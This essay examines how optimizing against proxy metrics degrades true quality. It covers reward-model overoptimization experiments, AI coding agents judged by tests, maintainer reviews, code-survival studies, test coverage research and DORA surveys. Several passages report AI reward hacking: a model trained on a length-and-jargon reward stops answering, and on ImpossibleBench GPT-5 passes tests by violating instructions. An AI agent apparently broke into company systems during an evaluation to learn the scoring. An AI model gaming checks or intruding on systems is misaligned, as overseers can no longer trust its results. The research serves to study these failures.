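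These experiments provide a mechanism for the shortcut rule that doesn't require bad faith or a conflict of interest. But they measure people's decisions, so they can't show how much worse a product becomes when its designers confuse a score with the goal.

### A judge and its imitation

Computers can optimize for a metric much harder than a factory worker can, and researchers can measure the results at every level of pressure. Much of this research concerns *reward models*. To train a language model, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and finding exactly where it fails would take an enormous number of human ratings.

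*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of a human. This "judge" had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against an imitation in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the imitation scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model toward answers that the imitation scores highly. The judge also scored the results, but its scores did not affect the optimization.

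With both methods, the judge's score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score continued to rise. These formulas fit the judge's score well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the judge's score, set so that the original language model averages zero. The distance d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, with α describing how much true score each unit of distance initially adds and β how quickly that benefit shrinks. The second formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

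With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n gives these results:

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In this example, the result is best with 148 answers and doesn't fall below the original model's average until there are about 24 million. Between those numbers, the result is still better than that average but worse than it would have been with less optimization.

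The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger imitations had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data generally helped too, although imitations trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed where the peak came.

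Penalizing the language model for moving too far from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh judgments looks more promising. If developers train a new reward model at each of k equal stages, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional true score of βd log k, so four stages would add twice as much as two. This prediction, which the researchers had not tested, assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up.

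A similar curve appears in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had GPT-4 judge how often the trained model's answers beat human ones. The reinforcement learning formula fit these results with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The researchers also tried correcting for answer length, but this did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut is not always enough.

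### How much data moves the peak

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far developers can optimize against a reward model trained on a given amount of data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate a 70-billion-parameter judge, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The trained models then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

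The highest true score rose very slowly, in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest imitations, log M fit about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

The paper also derives a theoretical limit on the improvement Δ in the true score:

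Δ ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true scores among possible answers, K is the largest KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a particular prompt. The limit depends on the smaller of K and the logarithm. If p is 1%, 600 comparisons support a K of about 2.6, equivalent to choosing the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, K can reach 8.7, equivalent to the best of about 16,000. Beyond that point, more optimization can't raise the limit without more data.

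This theory explains why the true score stops rising, but it doesn't imply that the score must fall. An ideal imitation would give each answer its expected true score based on the available data, or an average score if there were no relevant data. Optimizing harder for that imitation's score might not raise the true score, but on average it wouldn't lower it. The true score therefore falls because the actual imitations give some unusual answers scores that are much too high, so the fall doesn't show that every metric must eventually backfire.

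### Scoring well without doing the task

The proxies in those experiments were designed to predict the true score. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that did not depend on whether its answers were correct. The reward was based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answers.

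| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when the model gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

On 320 test questions, accuracy collapsed because the model almost stopped giving answers. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 responses, so it doesn't show that the model became better at law. Sahoo and Shenk call the behavior strategic abstention but acknowledge a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model had to put its answer at the end. By the end of training, its responses filled the whole limit, so many were probably cut off before the answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help settle the question.

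If the simpler explanation is right, the 256-token limit is an unusually literal example of the budget in the formal models. Tokens used to add length were not available for the final answer, and the reward depended only on length.

The experiment also shows that a second metric can fail to reveal the damage. During training, the researchers tracked a score that gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The test results imply that this score averaged about 0.10 before training and 0.035 afterward. It changed little even though correct answers nearly disappeared, because a model that guesses and a model that gives no answer both average close to zero.

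Other experiments give a model a legitimate test and check whether it respects the test's purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, takes programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so a model can pass only by violating them. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of the tasks in one version. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt and the model's access to the tests, which suggests that developers can reduce the behavior without changing the metric. Real tests seldom contradict their instructions so directly, so the 76% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would cheat in everyday work.

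The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

### From the laboratory to an engineering team

An artificial judge makes it possible to draw the whole curve, but the judge is itself a proxy for people. Language models trained on similar text may have the same blind spots, so a small model may imitate a large one more accurately than it would imitate a person. If so, real reward models could start to fail earlier than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. Today's models are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they tested.

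The short sessions are a bigger problem for the factory experiment. A session in Fujian lasted about three days, too short for customers to return faulty clocks or for managers to notice the faults and tighten inspections. Those responses would probably protect quality. But some damage, such as the problems caused by messy code, takes far longer than three days to appear.

The computer experiments also apply far more pressure than ordinary engineering does. A team that builds 30 versions of a model and keeps the best one has a d of only about 1.6. With the invented constants used earlier, it would still be on the rising part of the curve and would already have about 95% of the highest possible true score. This kind of decline may therefore be a small risk for small teams working by hand, provided their metric is a reasonable guide to the goal. A team that has software generate and score 60,000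 versions overnight puts much more pressure on its metric, even if no engineer works any harder.

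## Software that passes its tests: expert review and later maintenance

Software developers already have a metric in the number of automated tests a program passes, which a computer can calculate thousands of times a night. An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the right answer. In an online shop, a test might put items costing $5 and $7 in a basket, apply a 10% discount and check that the total is $10.80. Large projects have thousands of these tests, and developers rerun them after a change to check whether it broke anything.

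A test checks what the code does, not how well it is written. If a test expects a discounted total of $10.80, the code can pass whether it defines the discount once, in a clearly named place, or repeats it in six places. With six copies, whoever changes the discount next year has to find them all. Tests therefore don't measure readability, ease of change or consistency with the surrounding code, and a programmer can make all three much worse without failing a test.

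Tests also measure correct behavior imperfectly, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. The checkout might handle $5 and $7 correctly but crash on an empty basket. Code that passes its tests often has both bugs and poor quality, but it is a pure case of the shortcut rule only when it works and its quality is poor.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, rely on human review as well as tests. A programmer who wants to change the code opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits with an explanation. The project's *maintainers*, who are responsible for its code, read the request, often ask for changes, and *merge* the edits into the main version once they are satisfied.

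SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks made from old pull requests in 12 projects. It tests *coding agents*, which are language models that can read and edit files and run programs. Each task gives the agent a description of a real problem and the code as it was before a person fixed it. The agent's edits, called a patch, must pass two sets of tests: "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed on the old code, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which already passed on it.

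The benchmark's tasks are small. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives the size of a patch as 14 lines. By August 2025 the best models solved 70–75% of the tasks, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in 2026.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

In August 2025 METR published a small study of what test scores don't measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that the projects could merge none of them as written, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems.

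The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish those four patches. The original developers had spent about 1.3 hours per task, so an unfinished patch could still be a useful start. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects.

METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study in which real maintainers made the decision. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four versions of Claude had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

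Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the average test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their solutions to about 23% of tasks, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

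The measured gap could be too large because the maintainers might have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, making the human baseline too high. It could also be too small because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The tests were rarely too strict. Maintainers looked at patches the tests had rejected for 27 tasks and found a valid solution among them for only one task.

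The most important difference is that each model had one attempt, while the human patches had usually gone through rounds of comments and corrections. METR says it is not claiming that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems. It concludes that a 60% test score does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real problems without help.

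### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style. Because the tests missed these errors, they are a less reliable proxy for working code. Only the rejections for code quality clearly fit the shortcut rule.

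METR's comparison of models is more useful here than the overall gap. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, Claude Opus 4 had 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The testable version of the shortcut rule requires that a quality the metric omits be clearly worse than in a known alternative with nearly the same score, and GPT-5's code quality meets that requirement. The comparison doesn't show that a focus on tests caused the difference.

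It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was toward a smaller gap.

Code quality can also improve from one model to the next. According to METR, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. This is evidence against the strong form of the rule, in which everything outside the metric gets worse.

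### The same behavior with different structure

A maintainer weighs many qualities at once, so it's hard to tell from a rejection which one the code lacked. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed the structure of code on its own. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each built around one design decision. Functional tests checked whether a model's changes worked, and a separate structural check looked for the poor design that the task made tempting.

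In one task, the model has to write an "add" function that works first with whole numbers and later with three other types of number. Most models copied the function for each type. The researchers consider a template better, because it is a single definition that works for every type. Both solutions give correct sums, but the copies fail the structural check because every new type would need another copy.

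The researchers tested 23 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, which produced 483 results. Of these, 42 didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn the code into a working program. The table below breaks down the rest, with the lower row calculated from published percentages.

| | Passed the structural check | Failed the structural check | Share that failed the structural check |
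|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 175 | 64 | 27% |
| Failed the functional tests | 152 | 50 | 25% |

Anyone who relied on the functional tests would have accepted the 64 results with poor structure. But poor structure was almost as common in code that didn't work. Among the 15 patches in METR's August 2025 study, documentation and formatting problems were also about as frequent whether or not a patch passed the tests. If models were sacrificing structure to pass tests, one might expect passing code to be worse in other ways than failing code. These results look more like general neglect, although differences in difficulty between tasks could hide a trade-off.

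The 64 results don't show how often this happens in ordinary software. Zhu and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt models into poor design, and their checks often look for particular patterns in the text of the code. Some programmers might also consider four one-line copies of "add" acceptable. The template is easier to justify when the function is long or programmers often add new types.

Models did much worse on multi-step tasks, passing both checks on 20.6% of them, compared with 53.5% of single-step tasks. In a multi-step task, a model has to build on its own earlier decisions, so a poor design at the first step can make later steps harder.

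### Making the same change to human and agent code

The most direct way to find out how easily somebody can change a piece of code is to ask for a change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers deleted the contents of some functions from a project.
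2. An agent rewrote them, and its version had to pass the tests for the original behavior.
3. The agent then tackled the benchmark's usual task twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human original.

The later task, the agent doing it and the final tests were the same, so only the code underneath differed.

Agents solved fewer tasks on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), more in three, and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.2 points, but that was a single task in a set of 16. The average drop was 4.1 points for fixing bugs and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

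Small differences in how the agent's and human's code handled bad input or errors helped predict where agent code would cause failures. For example, the agent's version might silently continue with an empty value where the human version stopped with an error. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Standard measures of the underlying code's length and complexity did not predict these failures, so a team that added a complexity score to its tests would probably have missed them.

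People wrote the final tests for projects that contained the human code, so some tests may require that code's exact error messages or defaults. An agent's version could then fail just because it differs, even if it is equally sensible. This would still be a problem in a real project, because other parts of the program may depend on the old behavior.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a similar comparison on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found a smaller difference. They gave each agent a series of 20 requests from the history of a real project. When all the earlier work had passed hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on agent code as on human code, with a difference of at most four percentage points for every model compared. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 95.9% of requests when building on its own code and 96.5% when building on human code.

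Mistakes that nobody noticed did much more damage. Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed an error. After a missed error, the next request failed about twice as often. Averaged over ten models, the agents completed 51% of the 20-request series. Telling them once after each failed request that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised this to 59%. The agents couldn't reliably detect these failures themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time.

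These results make it less likely that poor structure is a serious obstacle for the newest agents. But Cuadron and Gupta also measured success with tests, and an agent made the later changes. A human maintainer might still find the code hard to read. The newest model in METR's review dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap the review found may not apply to newer models.

### What happens after merging

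Code that maintainers accept can still cause work later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers later changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agent code, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% lower to 45% higher.

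The reasons for changing agent-written and human-written code differed. Agent-written lines were corrected, such as through bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate, with a plausible range of 5% to 112%. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Agents also introduced possible high-severity security weaknesses at about 1.5 times the human rate per line. However, later changes to style and formatting were about half as common on agent code, so agent code was not worse in every quality outside the tests.

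Agent code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with an increase of about 6%. This is only a correlation, but it fits the formal models, in which a quality the metric leaves out is more likely to suffer when nobody protects it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favorable conclusion from 37,623 pull requests dated December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged request, Kraishan counted later changes over 90 days to the file it had changed most, then divided by the size of the request. None of the five agents caused more follow-up work per line than people did.

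Dividing the number of later changes by a request's size greatly affects the comparison. Two later changes count as 4 per 100 lines for a 50-line request, but only 0.4 for a 500-line request. The typical Claude Code request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Claude Code had the lowest follow-up rate per line, but its advantage over people was negligible before adjusting for size.

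Kraishan also counted how often developers reverted a merged request, which means undoing it.

| Who wrote the code | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 6.1% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ clearly from the human result. All six groups needed a maintainer or project owner to approve their code, yet Devin's code was more than twice as likely as Codex's to be undone. The products may also have received different kinds of work. If people gave Codex simpler jobs, its low rate would be weaker evidence of good code.

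### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Kraishan counted all follow-up changes to a file. Xia and Miller also found no clear difference across all changes, and saw the excess only when they looked at corrective work separately. The studies also covered different projects and mostly different months.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined how much such choices matter. It analyzed how long 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests lasted in 88 defensible ways, and repeated the designs of five earlier studies on the same lines.

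Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference in how soon developers changed agent and human code within the same projects. The result for corrective work depended on how they identified it. When they searched developers' descriptions of changes for keywords such as "fix", agent code received 32% less corrective work than human code. When language models read the descriptions, agent code received 37% more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

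Keywords can mislead because developers use "fix" for many things. One description began with "fix" but was about updating the code's style to pass an automatic check. The language models agreed with human readers about as well as two human readers agreed with each other, and the keywords did much worse. The 37% figure therefore deserves more weight, and it is fairly close to Xia and Miller's 49%. But after correcting for labeling errors, Rahman and colleagues found that about one change in four fixed a defect, for both agent and human code.

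The unit of analysis also mattered. One pull request contained 41.7% of the lines Devin had written, and developers later changed few of them. Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code if every line counts equally, but not as long if every pull request does.

Lines from the same project also tend to change together, so 10,000 lines from one project provide far less evidence than 10,000 from different projects. When the researchers ignored this, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code, but only three did when the researchers allowed for it. When they repeated Kraishan's measure of follow-up work on their own data and accounted for differences between projects, no agent differed clearly from people.

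Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, whichever method was used. That is not necessarily a good sign, since developers may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they don't understand it well enough to change it.

Together, the studies don't show that accepted agent code is a heavier maintenance burden overall. Xia and Miller's finding of extra bug fixes is plausible but not firmly established. All three studies leave out the patches that maintainers refused, so they are compatible with METR's finding that many patches aren't good enough to merge.

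### Speed improvements that nobody measured

Most tests don't measure how fast a program runs, even when a change is meant to make it faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes that agents made to improve performance in 582 projects. Only 11% of the changes included a performance test or benchmark.

The researchers took 30 merged changes and ran the code before and after each one. A change counted as a success only if it made the program at least 5% faster and achieved any specific improvement its description claimed.

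| Result | Merged changes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant improvement, or slower | 9 |

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the program's behavior on inputs that its tests didn't cover. A change that is only supposed to save time shouldn't normally do this, though a difference in behavior isn't always a bug.

In one case, the owner of an audio project merged an agent's 19-line change four minutes after opening the request. The change was meant to store some sound data so that the program wouldn't recalculate it each time the user zoomed in. The new code checked for stored data but never stored any, so in many cases the program still recalculated it.

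Qi and colleagues needed changes they could run in isolation, so the 30 they studied weren't a random sample. The study still gives an unusually clear example of an omitted quality, because speed was the stated goal and the projects could have measured it. In most of the failed cases, speed probably stayed the same rather than getting worse, so these cases fit "at the expense of" only in its weakest sense.

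### Did the tests cause the gap?

Code that passes its tests is often poor in other ways, and there are two main explanations. The first is that developers often train AI models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and a program's tests are a convenient check. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained this way would do better on tasks with automatic scores than on tasks without them. The second is that nobody asked the agents to do more than pass the tests.

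Agents often receive no instructions about quality. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave the models no guidance on maintainability. Many projects now keep a file of standing instructions for agents. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) summarizes earlier research on more than 2,300 of these files, which found that developers rarely use them to request readable or fast code.

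*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of attempts to improve AI-written code, found that stating quality requirements in the prompt helps less than expected, so missing instructions are not the whole problem. In one experiment, researchers told a model to act as a programmer who follows good practices for maintainability. Its code became simpler and had fewer warning signs of poor design, but was correct slightly less often. Giving the model examples to imitate made its code correct more often but added more warning signs.

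Those results come closer to showing a real trade-off than most of the evidence from code review does. They also show that the problem can occur in reverse, since a prompt that targets maintainability may reduce correctness. Of the 113 studies of prompting in the review, 79 also measured correctness, but only 15 measured side effects on any other quality.

*SWE-NFI* (2026) tested agents on tasks that explicitly asked them to improve existing code without changing its behavior. Claude Code preserved behavior most often, in 70% of cases. It also did comparatively well on error handling, but every agent improved the code's logic less than human developers had.

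Teams could easily ask agents to do some of the work they neglect. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents write new tests similar to those of human developers on the same projects, but are less likely to update or delete old tests that a change has made obsolete. The study suggests that teams explicitly ask agents to review the tests connected to the code they change.

So missing instructions probably explain only part of the gap. None of these studies shows that training on tests made models write worse code. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for writing code that maintainers would accept. They would then give both copies the same tasks, with no instructions about quality. If the second copy wrote clearly better code at the same test score, the choice of reward would explain at least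 some of the gap.

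## Surveys and records of engineering teams judged by numbers

Managers of software teams can't read all the code their engineers write, so many judge the work by numbers that software collects automatically. Each number leaves out something managers care about, and there is usually an easy way to raise it.

| Number | What it leaves out | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Whether the program needed them | Copy code instead of reusing it |
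| Tasks closed | How hard they were and whether the fixes last | Split one task into three |
| Test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) | Whether the tests would notice a wrong result | Write tests that run code but check nothing |
| Release frequency | Whether the changes work and anyone wants them | Release one change in ten pieces |
| Use of AI tools | Whether the output is any good | Give an AI agent pointless work |

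Not all of these do harm. Ten small releases are often safer than one large one, because if something breaks, there is less new code to search.

### Austin's account of measurement dysfunction

Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) is about what happens when managers reward people for numbers that cover only part of their job. He started from the multitask model, in which employees move effort toward whatever earns a reward, and added a customer who needs both the measured and the unmeasured work. The employees in his version also care somewhat about the customer, so they do some unmeasured work without a reward.

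As with the team that had ten hours a week, measurement helps at first, but later employees can raise the number only by neglecting the rest, and the customer ends up worse off than before. Austin called this dysfunction. These invented figures for a team judged by tasks closed show how it could look:

| Quarter | Tasks closed | Closed tasks that came back as bugs | Tasks finished for good |
|---|---|---|---|
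| Before measurement | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| First | 120 | 15 | 105 |
| Second | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Third | 150 | 70 | 80 |

A manager who sees only the tasks closed sees a 50% improvement and has no reason to stop.

Austin also distinguished two uses of measurement. *Motivational* measurement is meant to change how people behave, through pay, promotion or rank. *Informational* measurement helps people understand the work, for example by showing where a release got stuck. But employees can't tell what a manager will eventually do with a number. If they suspect it will affect their next review, they will try to raise it, which will make it less useful as information too.

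The book relies on the model and on interviews with eight experts in software measurement. It has no data on the true performance of real teams over time, so it can't show how soon the decline usually begins or how often it happens.

### Test coverage as a target

Test coverage is worth measuring because a test can't find a bug in code it never runs. But it makes sense as a target only if tests with higher coverage also find more bugs.

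Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. Each program had between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From these tests the researchers drew 31,000 random test suites, 1,000 at each of several sizes, from 3 tests to 3,000.

The researchers used *mutation testing* to measure how well each suite found faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The researchers calculated the share of all mutants that each suite killed, and the share it killed among mutants in code it ran. The second figure measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach.

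Their correlation measure is Kendall's τ (tau). When there are few ties and someone picks two suites at random, the one with higher coverage also kills more mutants with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is 97% if τ is 0.94 and 50% if τ is 0.

Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95, in large part because bigger suites both run more code and find more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was always lower. For Apache POI, a program that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so the suite with higher coverage was still the better of two at least 73% of the time. For Joda Time, which handles dates and times, it fell to almost zero. In general, the correlation among suites of the same size was moderate for all mutants and low for mutants in code that the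 suite ran.

One program, the database HSQLDB, had a correlation of −0.35 on the second figure even before the researchers held size fixed. Its high-coverage suites ran a lot of code without checking it closely. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as the one aviation rules require for the most critical software, were hardly more informative than counting the lines that ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding code that needs more tests but shouldn't be a quality target.

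Most teams raise coverage by writing more tests, so holding size fixed makes coverage look less useful than it is to them. A team that goes from 300 tests to 1,000 to meet a target will probably catch more bugs, even if counting the tests would have predicted this just as well. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Rahul Gopinath and colleagues, points out that developers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is good. Across a large set of open-source projects, the simplest kind of coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite killed. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in a paper Holmes co-wrote, later argued that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed at all.

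A bigger limitation for the shortcut rule is that nobody in the 2014 experiment was trying to raise coverage. The suites were random selections from tests that developers had written for ordinary reasons. An engineer who has to reach 80% by Friday can leave out the *assertions*, the lines that compare a result with the right answer. In the online shop, a test that runs the discount code without checking for a total of $10.80 adds as much coverage as one that checks the total. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) summarizes a study by Zhang and Mesbah that found a strong correlation between the number of assertions in a suite and the faults the suite found. Coverage is therefore likely to be a worse guide when engineers are trying to raise it than it was in the experiment, though the experiment can't show how much worse.

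Studies of real bugs have produced conflicting results on test coverage. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes a 2015 study that found a significant correlation between coverage and bug detection, and a 2017 study that found no significant link between a project's coverage and the bugs found after release. The results may differ because a project with high coverage can also be more complicated or have more users to report bugs.

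*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) is a replication that used tests written by language models. Coverage only weakly predicted which of one model's suites killed more mutants, whether or not the suites were the same size. Coverage was more useful for judging which model wrote better tests on average.

### The DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program at Google, has surveyed software professionals nearly every year since 2014. The surveys cover speed, including how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, and stability, including how many releases cause a failure. DORA has mostly found that faster teams have fewer failures, the opposite of what we would expect if speed usually came at the expense of stability. In the 2024 survey, the fastest group reported that 5% of its releases failed,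 compared with 40% in the slowest group. However, the second-fastest group reported a higher failure rate than the third-fastest, 20% compared with 10%.

This is good evidence against a general trade-off, since automated tests and small changes help with both speed and stability. But a comparison between teams can hide a trade-off within one of them. Suppose a well-equipped team releases 20 times a month and 5% of its releases fail, while a badly equipped team releases twice a month and 20% fail. If the first team's manager starts to reward releases, the team might skip some reviews and reach 30 releases a month, with 10% failing. It would be less stable than before, but a survey would still show it as both faster and more stable than the other team.

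*AI Impact Brief*, a vendor's summary of DORA's 2024 data, reports a predicted drop of 1.5% in speed and 7.2% in stability for every 25% increase in AI adoption. The 2025 report used survey responses from nearly 5,000 people (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*), 90% of whom used AI at work. The link between AI and speed had turned positive, but RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that the link with instability remained. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

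One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to put more code into each change, which can raise the failure rate even if the code is no worse. If every 100 lines have a 2% chance of breaking something, increasing a change from 100 lines to 500 raises its chance of failure from 2% to 9.6%. A team could avoid some of this increase by releasing its work in smaller changes.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, summarizes a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. In the report's model, the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If AI also let a team go from 100 releases a month to 120, its failures would rise from 5 to about 7 and its successful releases from 95 to about 113, which many companies would accept. The post also reports much more alarming increases in incidents, of 242% per pull request and nearly 60% per month. The two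 figures can describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which doesn't fit the faster output the post describes.

All DORA's survey results depend on what respondents remember and believe. Someone who is happy with their team may overrate both its speed and its stability, which would make the two appear correlated. That bias would also tend to make AI look good on every measure, so the finding of lower stability with AI is harder to dismiss. But people can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterward believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. A survey would have recorded only that belief. AI tools have improved enormously since then.

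Automatic records avoid this problem. CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests software, analyzed more than 28 million runs for a 2026 report. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, the average number of runs per team rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. CircleCI also found that AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to fix. These records support DORA on both points, but they cover only CircleCI's customers, and a count of runs doesn't show whether the software became more useful.

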